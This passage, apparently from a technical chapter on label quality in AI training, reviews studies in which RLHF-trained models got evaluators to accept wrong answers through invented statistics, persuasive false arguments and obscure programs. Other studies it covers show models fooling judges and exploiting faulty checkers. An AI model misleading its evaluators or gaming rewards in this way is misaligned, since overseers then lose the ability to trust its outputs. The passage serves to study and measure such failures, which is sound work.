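*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training can make human labels less accurate. The researchers used tasks with known correct answers so they could measure the evaluators' mistakes. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and evaluators with programming experience had ten minutes to test it.

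The team trained the question-answering model with two reward models, one fitted to judgements of similar arguments and the other to general preferences from a public chatbot-comparison site. For programming, the team rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, which roughly imitated how the evaluators checked programs.

| Task and training reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training | Change in approval (points) |
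|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 |
| Questions, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the models barely became more correct. In the terms above, a increased while r stayed about the same. When half the answers are wrong, a 24-point rise in a raises the average label by 12 points even if the answers are no better. Evaluators spent at least as much time on the trained models' answers as before. The models persuaded them with invented statistics, consistent arguments for wrong choices, and programs that were hard to read but passed the evaluators' own tests.

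Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since challenged these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. After correcting the bugs in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. The human judgements still show that people with limited time can accept many more wrong answers from one model than from another, but no longer reliably indicate how often standard training produces such a model.

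Other recent evidence comes mostly from automatic judges. Gupta and Joshi describe a medical experiment in which a judge scored answers against a list of criteria. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't meet grew from 39% to 65% during training. There was no such trend with a strong judge. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how preference data can tilt a reward towards uncritical agreement with the user. People who prefer to be told they are right make labelling errors that a policy can exploit.

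### Asking several labellers

Repeated labelling averages out independent mistakes. If three inspectors each err 20% of the time, their majority verdict is wrong 10.4% of the time, and with five inspectors this falls to 5.8%.

Labeling each episode several times is usually a poor way to measure a policy when episodes are easy to produce. Suppose a policy truly passes half its episodes, and the labels are wrong for 20% of passes and 20% of failures. After correcting for these known error rates, 300 labels on 300 different episodes estimate the true pass rate with a standard error of 4.8 points, compared with 6.3 points for three labels on each of 100 episodes. Repeated labeling is more useful when the same label is used many times, as with an RLVR answer key, or when an episode is harder to produce than to inspect.

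It does not correct mistakes the judges share. If none of the inspectors looks under the rug, they will all miss the dirt hidden there. One study in Gupta and Joshi's survey found that a panel of nine leading language-model judges was worth only about two independent votes. By the standard formula for correlated measurements, k judges whose errors have a correlation of c are worth k / (1 + (k − 1) × c) independent ones. Two votes from nine judges implies a correlation of about 0.44, and at that level even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than 2.3 independent ones. Better methods of combining the nine verdicts closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting.

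### Many cheap labels or a few careful ones

A designer with a fixed budget can also choose between cheap labels and careful ones. If errors are random and their rates are known, the earlier formula gives the rule of thumb that cheap labels are the better buy when their price, as a fraction of the price of careful ones, is below (1 − a − b)². At a tenth of the price, cheap labels are the better buy if both error rates are below about 34%.

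When cheap labels have systematic errors, the choice between cheap and careful labels depends on the budget. If the cheap labels have a bias of 5 points, collecting more of them won't bring the typical error below 5 points. An estimate from about 100 careful pass-or-fail labels has a standard error of 5 points, so a designer who can afford many more than 100 should buy careful labels, however cheap the others are.

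In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) found a similar pattern in experiments. They trained Llama-3 8B, a language model, to answer two-way classification questions, such as whether a proposed answer is correct. They trained it first on cheap labels from a much smaller model, then on correct labels. They set fictional prices of $1 for a correct label and $0.10 for a cheap one.

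| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels that were cheap |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

Buying only cheap labels worked best with the smallest budgets, because a handful of correct ones couldn't teach the model the task. A mixture worked best with medium budgets, and buying only correct labels worked best with the largest. At $257, a mixture with 90% cheap labels contains roughly 1,200 cheap labels and 135 correct ones, so the designer spends about half the money on each kind.

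Adding two worked examples to each question raised accuracy by up to 5 points at the same budget. Collecting correct labels for the examples the model was least certain about after its first stage of training raised accuracy by about 2 points at a budget of $257, but made no difference at $1,025. Larger models needed fewer labels. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% on a different test with only ten correctly labeled examples, which suggests that its earlier training already covered the material and the examples only had to show what the question was.

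These figures can't be used to budget a reinforcement-learning project. The small model had learned from 8,000 correct labels that the budget in the table doesn't include. More importantly, the large model was learning to classify fixed examples, so it couldn't produce answers that exploited the small model's mistakes. A policy in training can, so cheap labels are riskier in reinforcement learning than they appear in the table.

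### What a few careful labels can reveal

Designers can relabel a random sample of ordinary labelled episodes with a more careful procedure. They can then apply the corrected estimate a second time, with the ordinary label as the prediction and the careful one as the truth. If a policy passes half its episodes and ordinary labels are wrong 20% of the time in each direction, those labels have a correlation of 0.6 with the truth. By the ρ² rule, they save at most 36% of the careful labels, however many ordinary ones are available. If the designers knew the error rates and could rely on them to stay the same, they would need no new careful labels. Much of the value of ordinary labels therefore depends on the error rates staying the same, which designers can test only with careful labels on new behaviour.

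A modest sample is enough for a rough check. With 50 truly good and 50 truly bad episodes, a 20% error rate in either group has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. If the error rate on bad answers, a, rose from 41% to 65% during training, as in Wen and colleagues' first experiment, carefully checking 50 bad answers at the start and 50 at the end would show a difference of about 2.5 standard errors.

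The sample has to include episodes that passed. Appeals against rejections, like those of Cai and colleagues, and complaints about unfair rejections reveal false negatives but never false positives, which are the errors a policy can learn to exploit. Separate error rates for each type of behaviour are also more useful than one overall rate, since an inspector who is right 95% of the time may be wrong about nearly every hidden mess.

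Occasional careful labels don't necessarily stop exploitation. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty checker with a correct one on some training steps. When they used it on every tenth step, runs that had stalled made slow progress. Preventing a complete collapse required using it on every second step, and even then the model still produced the trigger. A correct check on one step in ten has only a tenth of the influence on training. The corrected reward would make up for this on average, but none of the studies described here has tested it against an exploitable checker.

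The careful procedure can also miss faults. In another experiment from the survey, a model trained against a judge that reasoned before answering learned to write text that fooled both that judge and the stronger one the experimenters used as their standard. Designers can test for this by planting known faults. El Mansouri and colleagues calibrated the AceMath reward model partly on deliberately spoiled answers, and it accepted only 2% of them. Such a test measures how well a judge spots the faults its designers thought of, but a policy in training may find others that the judge misses.
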